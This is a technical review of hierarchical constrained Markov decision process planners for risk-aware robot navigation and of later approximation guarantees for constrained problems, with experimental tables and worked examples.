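Feyzabadi and Carpin (2014), in *Risk-aware path planning using hierarchical constrained Markov Decision Processes*, started from a detailed CMDP in which a robot must minimize its expected path length while keeping its total expected risk within a budget. They had in mind autonomous forklifts that will share factory floors with people. Feyzabadi (2017) gives the details in *Robot Planning with Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

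The floor is a grid, and the risk of each cell depends on its distance from the nearest obstacle. A move succeeds with probability 0.8. The planner divides the grid into equal rectangles and averages the risks and transitions of the cells in each one, weighting the cells equally. It then solves the reduced problem to get a direction of travel for each rectangle. When the robot enters a rectangle, the planner solves a small problem over its cells to find a way into the next one.

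Feyzabadi tested the method on two factory floor plans, with five pairs of start and goal points on each and 100 runs per pair. The exact linear programs had 54,542 and 114,862 variables. The clustered method used 48 rectangles on the first floor and 90 on the second, and ran about 5 to 150 times faster. The table shows the averages for the second factory.

| Pair | Seconds, exact | Seconds, clustered | Path length, exact | Path length, clustered | Risk, exact | Risk, clustered |
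|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198.7 | 6.8 | 484.7 | 444.5 | 2,020 | 5,392 |
| 2 | 180.1 | 7.1 | 356.9 | 319.5 | 2,158 | 2,690 |
| 3 | 223.0 | 3.0 | 156.1 | 142.1 | 525 | 1,165 |
| 4 | 218.0 | 4.3 | 176.2 | 153.0 | 429 | 477 |
| 5 | 228.5 | 6.0 | 265.4 | 240.8 | 1,117 | 1,611 |

Feyzabadi considered the clustered plans comparable to the exact ones in eight of the ten cases. In the other two, pairs 1 and 3 in the table, the risk more than doubled.

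The path lengths suggest that the problem was more widespread. The exact planner finds the shortest average path that the risk budget allows, so any plan with a shorter average path must exceed the budget. On the second factory floor, the clustered paths were shorter for all five pairs, by margins too large to be sampling noise, so all five plans appear to have exceeded their budgets. Feyzabadi doesn't list the budgets, so it is unknown by how much.

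On the first floor, the clustered paths were 3% to 34% longer than the exact ones, and their risk ranged from 15% lower to 37% higher.

Fixed rectangles can also produce a plan that the robot can't follow. Feyzabadi and Carpin later tried them on a maze-like factory map, where walls cut through some of the rectangles. The policy sent the robot towards neighbouring rectangles that it couldn't reach from its side of a wall. Smaller rectangles could separate the two sides, and larger ones could include a way round, but any partition chosen without looking at the map fails on some possible map.

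### Growing clusters back from the goal

Feyzabadi and Carpin, in *HCMDP* (2015), replaced the rectangles with clusters that follow the map, and they developed the method further in 2017. They also swapped the roles of risk and path length, so the planner now minimises total risk while keeping path length within a budget.

The planner builds the clusters outwards from the goal:

1. It makes the goal a cluster of its own.
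2. It finds every unassigned state from which some action can lead into an existing cluster in one step.
3. It adds such a state to the cluster if the risk of that action is close to the cluster's average risk and the cluster is below a maximum size.
4. If a state can't join any cluster, it starts a new one.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until every state has a cluster.

The process always ends, because the goal is reachable from every state and each round assigns at least one more state.

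On a grid where the robot can reverse its moves, every cell that joins a cluster is next to a cell already in it. Each cluster is therefore connected, so a robot anywhere in it can reach any of its borders without leaving it. This is why the method works in the maze, where a wall can run along the edge of a cluster or stick into it but can't cut it in two.

Two risks count as close if they differ by less than a threshold, which Feyzabadi and Carpin set to the average difference between neighbouring cells. A high threshold groups cells with very different risks, while a low one produces many tiny clusters. The planner merges any cluster below a minimum size with the neighbour whose average risk is most similar, unless the result would be too large.

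Merging does not limit how much the risks of the combined cells may differ. In the warehouse example from the first section, the similarity test would give the dangerous cell at the blind corner its own cluster, but merging would then put it back with the safe cells. The robot could still avoid the cell, because the planner works out the moves within a cluster cell by cell. But the cluster's predicted risk would again be an average that understates the risk of the dangerous cell.

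The clustering does not use the constrained cost. This did little harm in the experiments, where every step has length 1 and all cells therefore have the same cost per step. If the budget limited energy use instead, the planner could merge a steep ramp with a level floor of similar risk and predict the same energy use for both.

### How the planner predicts a crossing

The planner uses simulated crossings to estimate what happens when the robot heads for a neighbouring cluster. In most tests, the number of simulated crossings was between 10% and 90% of the number of cells in the cluster.

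Each simulated robot starts at a random cell in the cluster, but a real one enters at the border. Suppose a cluster is a corridor of 20 cells and moves never fail. A robot that enters at one end and leaves at the other takes 20 steps. The average from a random cell is 10.5 steps, so the planner would predict about half the true length. For a robot that enters beside the exit, the same prediction would be about ten times too high. Simulating more crossings would estimate the 10.5 more precisely but would not correct either error.

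A second mismatch is that the simulated robot takes the path with the fewest steps to the border, whereas the planner that guides the real robot may choose a longer path to reduce risk. The predicted length can then be too low and the predicted risk too high.

The planner uses these estimates to solve the reduced linear program, which determines which cluster to head for next from each cluster. Each time the robot enters a cluster, the planner solves a small local CMDP over that cluster's cells and the cells just across the border with the next cluster.

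A robot that slips into the wrong cluster can continue from there, because the cluster-level policy covers every cluster. The planner solves local problems only for the clusters the robot visits, which saves much of the computation.

### Speed and quality in simulation

Feyzabadi and Carpin ran their main tests in 2017 on an outdoor terrain map with 12 pairs of start and goal points. The table compares the exact linear program to the clustered method with merging. The ranges cover all 12 pairs, and those for the clustered times also cover three sampling rates.

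| Maximum cells per cluster | Variables in the largest subproblem | Subproblems solved | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clusters (exact) | Over 65,000 | 1 | 43–1,303 |
| 100 | 348–392 | 3–10 | 1.4–8.5 |
| 200 | 704–800 | 2–6 | 1.0–5.2 |
| 400 | 1,388–1,560 | 2–4 | 1.7–8.1 |

Feyzabadi and Carpin report that the hierarchical methods were 17 to 1,000 times faster. The gain depended on the settings, and for one pair it was only about fivefold with clusters of up to 400 cells. The times include only solving the linear programs, not forming clusters or simulating crossings. A robot that has to rebuild its clusters after the map changes would therefore gain less than the reported speedups.

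The clustered method also needed less memory. When Feyzabadi doubled the resolution of the maps in both directions, which makes the linear program about four times larger, the exact method ran out of memory but the clustered method still found a plan.

The exact planner usually had the lowest risk, as expected, and Feyzabadi and Carpin describe the losses from clustering as modest. In their 2015 tests, larger clusters gave slightly lower risk, and leaving out the merging step generally gave worse results. The fixed rectangles did well on the terrain map because that map has no walls.

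For two pairs of points, some clustered plans had a lower risk than the exact plan, but only because the planner had raised the limit on path length, which allowed a longer detour around the dangerous areas. Comparing risk alone would make the clustered method look better than the exact one, even though these plans exceeded the original limit.

On the maze map, where the exact program would have had more than 41,000 variables, the clustered method took 2 to 10 seconds for four pairs of points. Cluster size affected the time much more than the number of simulated crossings did.

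### Choosing the size of the clusters

Feyzabadi and Carpin varied the maximum cluster size on three problems from each map. The planner was fastest when the maximum was about 1% of all cells, and the risk and path length changed little across the sizes tested. They suggest 1% as a starting point.

A rough calculation suggests why. With $n$ cells and clusters of $m$ cells, the cluster-level problem has about $n/m$ states and each local problem about $m$. The larger of these two numbers is smallest when

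$$m=\sqrt{n}.$$

The terrain map has about 16,000 cells, so $m$ would be about 127, or 0.8% of the map. The maze has about 10,000 cells, so $m$ would be about 100, or 1%. The rule may therefore depend on the size of these maps. On a map with a million cells, the same calculation gives clusters of 1,000 cells, or 0.1%. Clusters of 1% would instead have 10,000 cells each, and every local program could have 40,000 variables.

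The rule also applies only to speed. When Feyzabadi and Carpin later compared risk and path length in a robot simulator, they preferred clusters of up to 200 cells. The map was about 22 m by 20 m with half-metre cells, so it had at most about 1,740 cells, and a 200-cell cluster covered more than a tenth of it.

Larger clusters can improve the plan in this method because the planner works out the moves within each cluster cell by cell, whereas they usually make the plan cruder in a model that assigns one action to a whole cluster. The planner is short-sighted mainly at the borders, because a local problem ends as soon as the robot reaches the next cluster.

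Suppose a robot can leave its cluster by exit A, at a risk of 2, or by exit B, at a risk of 3. Crossing the next cluster adds a risk of 10 from A but 1 from B. The local planner counts only the risk of leaving the first cluster, so it chooses A, for a total of 12. If the two clusters were merged, it would compare the totals and choose B, for a total of 4.

Feyzabadi and Carpin expect the loss to grow as clusters shrink, but this can't hold down to clusters of a single cell. At that size, the cluster-level problem would be the ground problem itself, apart from sampling error, and the loss would almost disappear. A single cluster containing everything except the goal would also remove the loss, provided its local problem had the original budget. The loss must therefore be greatest at some intermediate cluster size, and the experiments don't show which.

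### Trials with a simulated and a real robot

The robot simulator modelled a wheeled Pioneer P3AT on two surfaces. Feyzabadi and Carpin executed each action 100 times and estimated that a move succeeded with probability 0.66 on one surface and 0.51 on the more slippery one. They compared three planners on a circuit of four trips. The first minimised risk without a budget, the second solved the exact CMDP, and the third used clusters.

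The planner without a budget took long, safe routes, while the exact constrained planner cut through riskier areas to stay within the limit on length. The clustered planner approached one of the points by the short, risky route but left it by the long, safe one. It had found no solution within the limit for the trip away from that point, so it had raised the limit. The results were similar on both surfaces.

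The trials with a real P3AT took place in a university building of 42 m by 71 m. The robot made each of four trips between fixed points ten times with each planner, driving more than 5.5 km in over 25 hours of autonomous operation. With clusters of up to 400 cells, the clustered planner came close to the exact planner in average risk and average path length.

This shows that the method can run on a real robot and produce sensible routes, but it is weak evidence that the method keeps to a budget. Ten runs per trip give only a rough estimate of an average. Path length, the constrained quantity, is also easy to predict because every step counts the same. A budget for collisions would have been a much harder test, since most steps add nothing to the total and a few add a lot.

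### What the guarantee covers

Feyzabadi and Carpin proved two theorems about the method. The first is that, as the number of simulated crossings grows without limit, a state's cluster can reach the goal cluster in the reduced problem if the state can reach the goal in the ground problem.

The proof lists the clusters along a ground path to the goal. Wherever the path moves from one cluster to the next, at least one cell has an action that can cross the border. The simulation sometimes starts from that cell, and some of those attempts succeed, so the planner eventually records a positive probability for the transition. If a cluster of 100 cells has one such cell, and the move across succeeds with probability 0.8, each simulated robot has a 0.008 chance of starting there and crossing at once. The chance that none of 90 robots does so is about 49%. In practice the planner is much less likely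 to miss the transition, because robots that start elsewhere in the cluster also head for the border.

The second theorem states that, with enough samples, the planner always builds a reduced problem that has a solution. The planner ensures this by raising every budget, by 10% in the experiments, whenever the linear program has no solution, and then trying again. Some policy reaches the goal at a finite predicted cost, so the budgets become large enough after finitely many raises.

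The proof also gives a maximum number of raises, assuming that the robot takes each cluster-level action at most once on average. That assumption may be false if the robot often slips back into a cluster and has to try again. The planner would still find a solution, but later. A budget of zero is a more serious exception, because raising zero by 10% leaves it at zero.

The theorem counts a problem as "solvable" if the robot can reach the goal under some budget, even if it can't under the one the user set. For example, if the goal is at least 60 steps away and the limit is 40, the exact planner finds that the problem has no solution, but the clustered planner keeps raising the limit until a route fits. Feyzabadi's thesis presents the method as guaranteed to find a valid solution whenever the exact planner does, but "valid" here can't mean within the original budget.

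Raising all the budgets together can also loosen a limit that was not causing the difficulty. Suppose a robot has 100 seconds for a trip and a budget of 0.1 expected collisions, and the fastest route in the reduced problem takes 105 seconds. Raising both budgets by 10% gives the robot 110 seconds, which is enough, but also increases the collision budget to 0.11. In 2015 Feyzabadi and Carpin mentioned the option of raising one budget at a time. A user would probably prefer that the planner never raise a safety limit.

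The stated reason for raising budgets is that the simulated crossings may overestimate costs and so make a feasible problem look infeasible. If the planner underestimates the cost, as in the corridor where it predicts 10.5 steps instead of 20, the reduced problem has a solution at the first attempt and the planner leaves the budget unchanged. The robot can then exceed the original budget without warning, because the algorithm never checks the true cost of the finished plan.

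Feyzabadi and Carpin acknowledge that the raised budgets may end up above the original ones. They say their theorems don't cover optimality or how fast the estimates converge. They leave bounds on the loss to future work and think tight ones might not be easy to find.

### The budget inside each cluster

A last difficulty arises during execution. The cluster-level program checks the budget against the predicted cost of each crossing, but the true cost depends on the local plans. The published algorithm gives the local solver only the robot's current state and the border cells it should reach. Feyzabadi and Carpin call the local problems CMDPs but do not specify their budgets, and the algorithm does not record how much of the budget the robot has already used.

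The choice matters a great deal. Suppose a trip is limited to 60 steps and crosses six clusters, each predicted to take 10 steps.

| Limit in each local problem | Highest expected total the local limits allow |
|---|---|
| None | No limit |
| The full 60 steps | 360 steps |
| The predicted 10 steps | 60 steps |

Without a local limit, a planner that minimises risk could take any detour that lowers risk, however long. If every local problem had the full budget, each local plan could stay within its own limit while the whole trip took six times as long as allowed.

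If the predicted length were the local limit, the total would stay within 60 steps as long as the robot crossed only those six clusters. Ding and colleagues did something close to this with exposure to threats. But some local problems would then have no solution, as in the 20-cell corridor, where the robot needs 20 steps and the limit would be 10.5. The planner would have to move part of the budget from another cluster or replan the whole route. Hong and Williams (2022) point out in *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* that the local problems are no longer independent when they share a budget.

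## Guarantees for constrained problems on a reduced state space, 2013 to 2026

Feyzabadi and Carpin left open how much reward their clustering loses and how far a plan can exceed its budget. Researchers in control theory studied both questions for problems with continuous states, such as a position or a water level. These problems have infinitely many states, so a planner can't write down the exact linear program and has to reduce the problem first. Later work proved similar guarantees for rounded budgets and for large groups of similar agents.

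### The right value without a feasible policy

*Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (1994) treats problems with countably many states. The linear program for such a problem has infinitely many variables, so the paper introduces finite approximations of it.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2013), in *Finite Linear Programming Approximations of constrained discounted Markov decision processes*, use finite linear programs to approximate constrained problems with continuous states. They assume that every transition has a density relative to one fixed probability distribution, and they replace this distribution with one on finitely many points. A sequel, *Stochastic approximations of constrained discounted Markov decision processes* (2014), uses a random sample of points instead. Both papers assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are Lipschitz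 continuous, meaning that they change at a limited rate with the state and action. Under these conditions, the optimal value of the finite program converges to that of the original problem, and both papers bound the rate of convergence. *Approximation of Constrained Average Cost Markov Control Processes* gives explicit error bounds on the optimal value for problems without discounting.

A planner that knows the optimal value can decide whether a larger budget is worthwhile, but it still needs a policy to execute. Suppose the budget is 5 and a reduced problem with $n$ points understates the cost of every policy by $1/n$. If the planner chooses a policy with a predicted cost of 5, the true cost is $5+1/n$. As $n$ grows, the predicted reward approaches the correct value, but the policy exceeds the budget for every $n$.

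Saldi (2018), in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, points out that the earlier papers do not show that the finite models' policies are feasible or that their true rewards approach the optimum. He proves both, but requires a bounded state space, which Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau do not.

### How Saldi's grid works

The planner places grid points so that every state is within a chosen distance of one of them. It assigns each state to the cluster of its nearest grid point, then builds and solves the reduced CMDP as in the first section, with any cluster weights and the original budgets. To act, it finds the grid point nearest to the current state and draws an action with the probabilities computed for that point.

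This procedure discretises only the states. If the actions are continuous too, the reduced linear program still has infinitely many variables, and the planner has to discretise the actions separately.

Saldi's first theorem is that the optimal value of the reduced problem converges to the true one as the grid becomes finer. It requires continuous rewards and costs, a policy that stays strictly under every budget (the slack condition), and weakly continuous transitions, so that nearby states lead to nearby distributions of next states. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, but its conditions are weaker than those of Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau.

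The proof gets around the failure of Bellman's principle by putting a price on the constrained cost. With one budget $B$ and a price $\lambda$ per unit of cost, define

$$G(\lambda)=\max_{\pi}\big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)\big]+\lambda B.$$

The lowest value of $G(\lambda)$ over all multipliers $\lambda\ge 0$ equals the best reward achievable within the budget. For any fixed $\lambda$, the maximisation has no budget constraint, so existing results on grids show that the reduced problem's version of $G(\lambda)$ converges to the true one.

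Slack in the constraint keeps the multiplier $\lambda$ that minimizes $G(\lambda)$ from growing without limit as the grid changes. Saldi multiplies all totals by $1-\gamma$, so rewards between 0 and 1 per step give a scaled total between 0 and 1. If some policy stays under the budget by $\zeta$, then $G(\lambda)$ is at least $\lambda\zeta$ and its minimum is at most 1, so the minimizing $\lambda$ is at most $1/\zeta$. Saldi doubles this bound because the reduced problem may have only half the slack. Convergence is uniform over this range of $\lambda$, so the minimum also converges.

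### Why policies need smoother transitions

Weak continuity does not guarantee that the policy is feasible. Suppose a robot starts at a known position and makes one move without noise. At its new position, it can take a shortcut, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or do nothing, with no reward and no cost. The budget is 0.5, so the best policy takes the shortcut half the time and earns 0.5.

Suppose the starting cluster also contains positions from which the move ends slightly further to the right. In the reduced problem, the robot lands in one of two neighbouring clusters, L and R, with probability 0.5 each. Taking the shortcut only in L has a predicted reward of 0.5 and a predicted cost of 0.5, so it is optimal. But the real robot always lands in L, where its cost is 1, twice the budget. Taking the shortcut only in R is also optimal in the reduced problem, but would give the real robot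 no reward. A solver that returns a corner of the feasible set would choose one of these two policies. If a cluster border falls in the same place on every grid, refining the grid doesn't help, even though the reduced problem always has the correct optimal value of 0.5.

Saldi's second theorem therefore requires continuity in total variation distance. Without noise, two different starting positions lead to different end points, and the distance between these outcomes is 1 however close the starts are. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, starts that are 0.1 apart lead to distributions about 0.04 apart. On a fine grid, the real robot then lands in each cluster with nearly the same probability as in the reduced problem. Saldi's running example is a system such as a reservoir, a fishery or an inventory, whose next state depends on the current state, the action and random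 noise. Such a system meets the stronger condition if its dynamics are continuous and the noise has a continuous density.

Under this condition, the planner can get a feasible policy whose reward is within any chosen $\kappa$ of the best. The construction divides $\kappa$ into three equal parts:

1. Choose a margin $\delta$ so small that lowering the true budget from $B$ to $B-\delta$ reduces the best reward by less than $\kappa/3$. Slack makes this possible.
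2. Choose a grid so fine that, with the budget $B-\delta$, the optimal values of the reduced and original problems differ by less than $\kappa/3$.
3. Make the grid finer if necessary, so that the chosen policy's true reward is within $\kappa/3$ of its prediction and its true cost is within $\delta$ of its prediction.

The policy has a predicted cost of at most $B-\delta$, so its true cost is at most $B$.

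### How many grid points the guarantee needs

To turn convergence into numbers, Saldi assumes that the rewards, costs and transitions are Lipschitz continuous and that the states lie in a bounded region with $d$ dimensions. With $n$ grid points, the distance from a state to the nearest point shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$, and so does the bound on the error in the optimal value. A feasible policy within $\kappa$ of the best reward needs at most about

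$$n=\Big(\frac{C}{\kappa}\Big)^d$$

grid points, where the constant $C$ depends on the slack, the discount factor and the Lipschitz constants. Halving $\kappa$ multiplies the number of points by $2^d$, which is 64 for a robot with three coordinates for position and three for velocity. Halving the slack can have nearly the same effect, because it doubles the limit on the price of the constrained cost.

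The constant can be large. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, rewards and costs are between 0 and 1 per step, and the Lipschitz constants are 1. Suppose also that the slack is 0.2 and the permitted loss is 0.1, both on Saldi's scaled totals. His formulas then require about 6,600 grid points on a unit interval, 87 million on a unit square and 1.5 trillion on a unit cube. The margin on the budget is only about 0.003. These grid sizes are sufficient, and a much coarser grid may do just as well on a particular problem, but the theorem then doesn't guarantee that the policy is feasible.

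The requirement is much stricter when risk changes sharply. In the warehouse zone from the first section, the collision risk jumps from 0 to 0.5 at the edge of one cell, so the risk is discontinuous and the theorem does not apply. If the risk instead rose to 0.5 over 1% of the map's width, the Lipschitz constant of the cost would be 50, and the number of grid points in two dimensions would increase from 87 million to about 180 billion.

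Saldi also treats average reward per step without discounting. This further requires the next-state distributions of all state-action pairs to have some minimum part in common. The influence of the starting state then shrinks exponentially in the number of steps $t$ under every policy, while the error from the grid after $t$ steps is at most proportional to $t\,n^{-1/d}$. Balancing the two requires $t$ to grow with the logarithm of $n$, so the final bound is worse than the discounted one by a logarithmic factor.

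### Rounding the budget instead of the states

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) instead allows error only in the budget. Its algorithm finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best feasible one and exceeds the budget by at most a chosen $\varepsilon$, or correctly reports that no feasible policy exists. It does not require slack in the constraint.

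The algorithm adds the remaining budget to the state. Suppose the robot is in state $s$ and may incur an expected cost of at most $b$ from now on. It chooses an action $a$ and also a budget $b_{s'}$ for every possible next state, subject to

$$c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b_{s'}\le b.$$

In the earlier example with two corridors, the planner now finds the onward budgets of 2 and 0 as part of choosing an action. Because the state includes the remaining budget, Bellman's principle holds again, and the planner can work backwards from the final step.

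Computation is difficult because the number of possible budgets can grow exponentially, and because dividing one budget among many next states is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. McMahan handles the division by going through the next states one at a time. The planner stores only the expected cost it has assigned so far, rounded up to a multiple of a small unit $\ell$. It also rounds the budgets up to multiples of $\ell$ and relaxes the budget check enough to allow for the rounding.

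Because the planner always rounds the budgets up, every policy that was feasible before is still available, so it loses no reward. The price is that the true cost may exceed the budget. With $S$ states, the excess grows by at most $\ell(S+1)$ at each of $H$ steps, and rounding the initial budget adds at most $\ell$. Setting

$$\ell=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+(S+1)H}$$

keeps the total excess below $\varepsilon$. With 100 states, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the unit is about 0.0001. If total costs range from 0 to 10, each state has about 100,000 possible budgets, which makes ten million combinations of state and budget.

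This reduction differs from clustering the ground states because McMahan enlarges the state space and then limits how much it grows. The method therefore does not help with a problem that already has a trillion states.

### Which policies and constraints McMahan's method covers

If a planner may randomise and every budget limits an expected total, the ordinary linear program gives an exact answer in polynomial time. McMahan's result matters when policies must be deterministic or when there are other types of constraint. The lay summary of *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes an autonomous vehicle that must never run out of fuel on the way, must keep its expected carbon dioxide emissions under a limit, and must have only a small probability of excessive wear.

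| Type of constraint | What the original problem requires | What the computed policy guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The expected total cost is at most $B$ | The expected total cost is at most $B+\varepsilon$ |
| Almost sure | The total cost is at most $B$ in every possible run | The total cost is at most $B+\varepsilon$ in every possible run |
| Chance | The total cost exceeds $B$ with probability at most $p$ | The total cost exceeds $B+\varepsilon$ with probability at most $p+\varepsilon$ |

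Each type also has an anytime version, which applies the limit to the running total at every step, and a planner can combine several types. The guarantees hold for deterministic and randomised policies. The policies depend on the remaining budget as well as the ground state, so the controller has to track the budget while it acts. Chance constraints also need the accumulated cost in the state, which makes the problem larger still.

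The tolerance in the last row can be large relative to a small permitted probability. With $p=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the failure probability may be twice the limit. Keeping the excess within a tenth of the limit would require $\varepsilon=0.001$.

McMahan bounds the running time for $m$ constraints by a quantity proportional to

$$\frac{H^{6m+1}\,S^{4m+2}\,A}{\varepsilon^{3m}},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. There is also a factor for the range of the costs. With one constraint, doubling the number of states multiplies this bound by 64, and halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 8. With two constraints, the factors are 1,024 and 64. The time is polynomial for any fixed number of constraints but exponential in that number. McMahan shows that some such growth is unavoidable, since even finding a policy that exceeds its budgets by at most $\varepsilon$ is NP-hard when the number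 of constraints may grow with the problem. NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

Some violation is also unavoidable for a fast algorithm. With two or more constraints, even finding a deterministic policy that meets them exactly is NP-hard. Running the algorithm with a budget of $B-\varepsilon$ keeps the policy within the real budget, but a deterministic policy may then earn far less reward. If a shortcut gives a reward of 10 and uses exactly 1 unit of budget, a budget of 1 permits it and a budget of 0.99 doesn't, so the reward falls from 10 to 0. A randomised policy could still take the shortcut 99% of the time.

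An earlier paper by McMahan, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024), makes the opposite trade. The planner tracks how much reward it still has to earn and rounds this amount down. This relaxes the reward requirement, so the policy may earn slightly less, but its cost doesn't rise. The method handles only one constraint and does not cover chance constraints.

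McMahan tested the 2025 algorithm on the knapsack problem, a special case of a constrained MDP with one step per item. He compared it with a standard approximation algorithm and with a method that learns how to set the later budgets. All three found high-value selections. The standard algorithm was the slowest but always stayed within the weight limit, and McMahan's algorithm almost always did. The learning method was the fastest and exceeded the limit most.

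For continuous states, McMahan divides the state range into intervals and then applies the same algorithm. The policy can now lose up to $\varepsilon$ in reward as well as exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$. The theorem covers a single continuous variable, with Lipschitz rewards, costs and transitions. McMahan states the result for expectation, almost-sure and anytime almost-sure constraints, but not for chance constraints. The number of intervals grows as $1/\varepsilon$, so with one constraint, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound on the running time by 512 instead of 8.

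### Replacing many agents with proportions

A problem can also be large because it has many similar agents. Suppose a city maintains 1,000 identical pumps, each working, worn or broken. Together they have $3^{1000}$ joint states, a number with 478 digits. If only the number of pumps in each condition matters, 501,501 states remain. This first reduction is exact, because exchanging two identical pumps changes nothing.

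Mean-field control goes further and treats the proportions as if the population were infinite. Under this assumption, if each working pump breaks with probability 0.1, exactly 10% of the working pumps break at each step. In a real group of 100 working pumps, the share that breaks has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, which falls to 0.3 points in a group of 10,000. The random variation shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of agents.

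In *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*, Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2024) extended this method to problems with a budget. One example is repairing infrastructure with limited money after a disaster. Each agent chooses its action based on its own state and the proportion of the population in each state. The planner maximises the average reward per agent, subject to a limit on the average cost per agent.

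A policy that stays within the budget in an infinite population may exceed it in the real one, and vice versa. Mondal and colleagues therefore compare three problems. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference in any policy's cost between the two populations.

- A policy that costs at most $B-2\delta$ in the real population costs at most $B-\delta$ in the infinite one.
- A policy that costs at most $B-\delta$ in the infinite population costs at most $B$ in the real one.

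The planner solves the middle problem, with an infinite population and a budget of $B-\delta$. Its policy is feasible for the real agents. It also earns nearly as much as the best real policy under the budget $B-2\delta$, which loses at most a fraction $2\delta/\zeta$ of the possible range of rewards, where $\zeta$ is the slack. Errors in predicting the reward add a further loss. Both kinds of error are proportional to

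$$\frac{\sqrt{|X|}+\sqrt{|U|}}{\sqrt N},$$

where $|X|$ and $|U|$ are the numbers of states and actions of a single agent. If the rewards, costs and transitions don't depend on what share of the population takes each action, the term with $|U|$ disappears.

Quadrupling the number of agents halves the error, but a planner usually can't choose that number. A city with 50 pumps has to accept the error for 50 pumps, while a designer who finds Saldi's grid too coarse can add points.

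The theorem also assumes that the agents influence one another only weakly. It requires $\gamma S_P<1$, where $S_P$ is at least 1 and grows with how strongly each agent's transitions and policy respond to the proportions. $S_P$ must be below 1.25 at $\gamma=0.8$, but at $\gamma=0.99$ it must be below about 1.01, so close to 1 that the agents can barely interact. Rewards and costs must also respond to the proportions at a limited rate, so the theorem does not cover a penalty that starts abruptly when half the pumps fail.

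Mondal and colleagues also give a learning algorithm that finds a policy with the same order of error $e$ from about $1/e^6$ samples. Since $e$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, a population ten times as large has a smaller error, but reaching it takes about 1,000 times as many samples.

The budget limits the average cost over all agents, so a small group can have a very high cost. If 10 of 1,000 delivery robots have one collision on every trip and the rest never do, the average is only 0.01 collisions per trip.

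### Limiting the chance of any failure during a run

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, minimise control effort or fuel use under a joint chance constraint. This constraint requires the probability that the system stays in a safe set throughout a run to be at least $\alpha$.

The standard planner averages effort over all runs, including failed ones. A robot that has to reach its target 60% of the time can then save effort by giving up at the start of the other 40%. Schmid and colleagues count only the effort of successful runs. In their smallest example, one action takes no effort and always fails, while another takes one unit of effort and succeeds half the time. If the required success probability is 25%, the standard planner uses the second action only half the time. Under the new objective, using it every time is also optimal and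 doubles the success rate, so the paper adds a second optimisation that picks the safest optimal policy.

The decision to count a run depends on its outcome and total effort, so Schmid and colleagues add the accumulated effort to the state, along with a failure state that the system can't leave. After the last step, an extra action decides whether the run counts. The probability that a run counts and is safe must be at least $\alpha$. The result is an ordinary CMDP, which the planner solves by putting a Lagrange multiplier on the constraint and mixing policies.

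For continuous problems, the planner divides positions, accumulated effort and actions into cells and uses one representative point from each. If a policy has a safety of $\alpha$ in the reduced problem, its safety in the real system is at least

$$\alpha-T\,h\,V\,\Delta.$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $\Delta$ is the diameter of the largest position cell, and $V$ is roughly the area or volume of the safe set on a regular grid. The constant $h$ limits how fast the density of the next position changes with the current position. Moving the robot within a cell changes the density at each possible next position by at most $h\Delta$. Integrating this over the safe set gives an error of at most $hV\Delta$ per step, and the errors can accumulate over all $T$ steps.

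The width of the cells for accumulated effort doesn't appear in the bound. While the real system runs, the controller adds up the effort of the representative points instead of the true effort. It therefore updates its running total exactly as the reduced problem does, so rounding the total causes no extra safety error. The rounding can still make the policy less efficient, and the paper gives no bound on that loss.

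To guarantee a true safety of $\alpha$, the planner can require $\alpha+ThV\Delta$ in the reduced problem, provided that this value is at most 1 and some policy achieves it. The margin shrinks in proportion to the cell diameter, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

In the paper's experiments, a vehicle on a 10 by 10 map had 15 steps to reach a target. The planner divided the map into 2,500 cells and the accumulated effort into 225 levels, giving 562,500 states. Solving the problem for one penalty value took 80 to 110 seconds. The table shows the average effort of successful runs, estimated from 1,000 simulated runs, when the planner aimed for a success probability of 0.6.

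| Map | Standard objective | Effort counted only for successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple obstacle | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Obstacle with a narrow slit | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Scattered obstacles | 9.21 | 7.04 |

The new objective reduced the effort of successful runs by between 1% and 24%. Failed runs used much more effort than before, because the vehicle was now trying to reach the target.

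These experiments support the new objective, but the safety bound is far too weak to be useful for them. The noise in the vehicle's position has a standard deviation of about 0.16 on each axis, which gives $h\approx24$ when the vehicle is almost stationary. With 15 steps, a cell diameter of 0.28 and a safe area close to 100, the bound on the loss of safety is about 10,000, although no probability can fall by more than 1. Reducing the bound to 0.4, the most that a target of 0.6 leaves room for, would take about 1.7 trillion position cells instead of 2,500. The evidence that the policies were safe enough comes from the simulated runs. An interval model stores the lowest and highest transition probabilities in each cluster, so it would use the actual variation there instead of one worst-case constant for the whole map.

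### The guarantees compared

| Result | What the planner reduces | Main assumptions | Reward loss | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saldi | Continuous states, to a grid | Bounded state space, smooth transitions, slack | At most a chosen $\kappa$, with about $(C/\kappa)^d$ points | None, after tightening the budget |
| McMahan, finite states | Possible remaining budgets, to multiples of $\ell$ | Finite horizon or discounting, bounded costs, fixed number of constraints | None | At most a chosen $\varepsilon$ |
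| McMahan, continuous states | Remaining budgets and one state variable | As above, with Lipschitz rewards, costs and transitions | At most $\varepsilon$ | At most $\varepsilon$ |
| Mondal and colleagues | Joint states of $N$ agents, to proportions | Identical agents, weak interaction, slack, large $N$ | Shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ | None, after tightening the budget |
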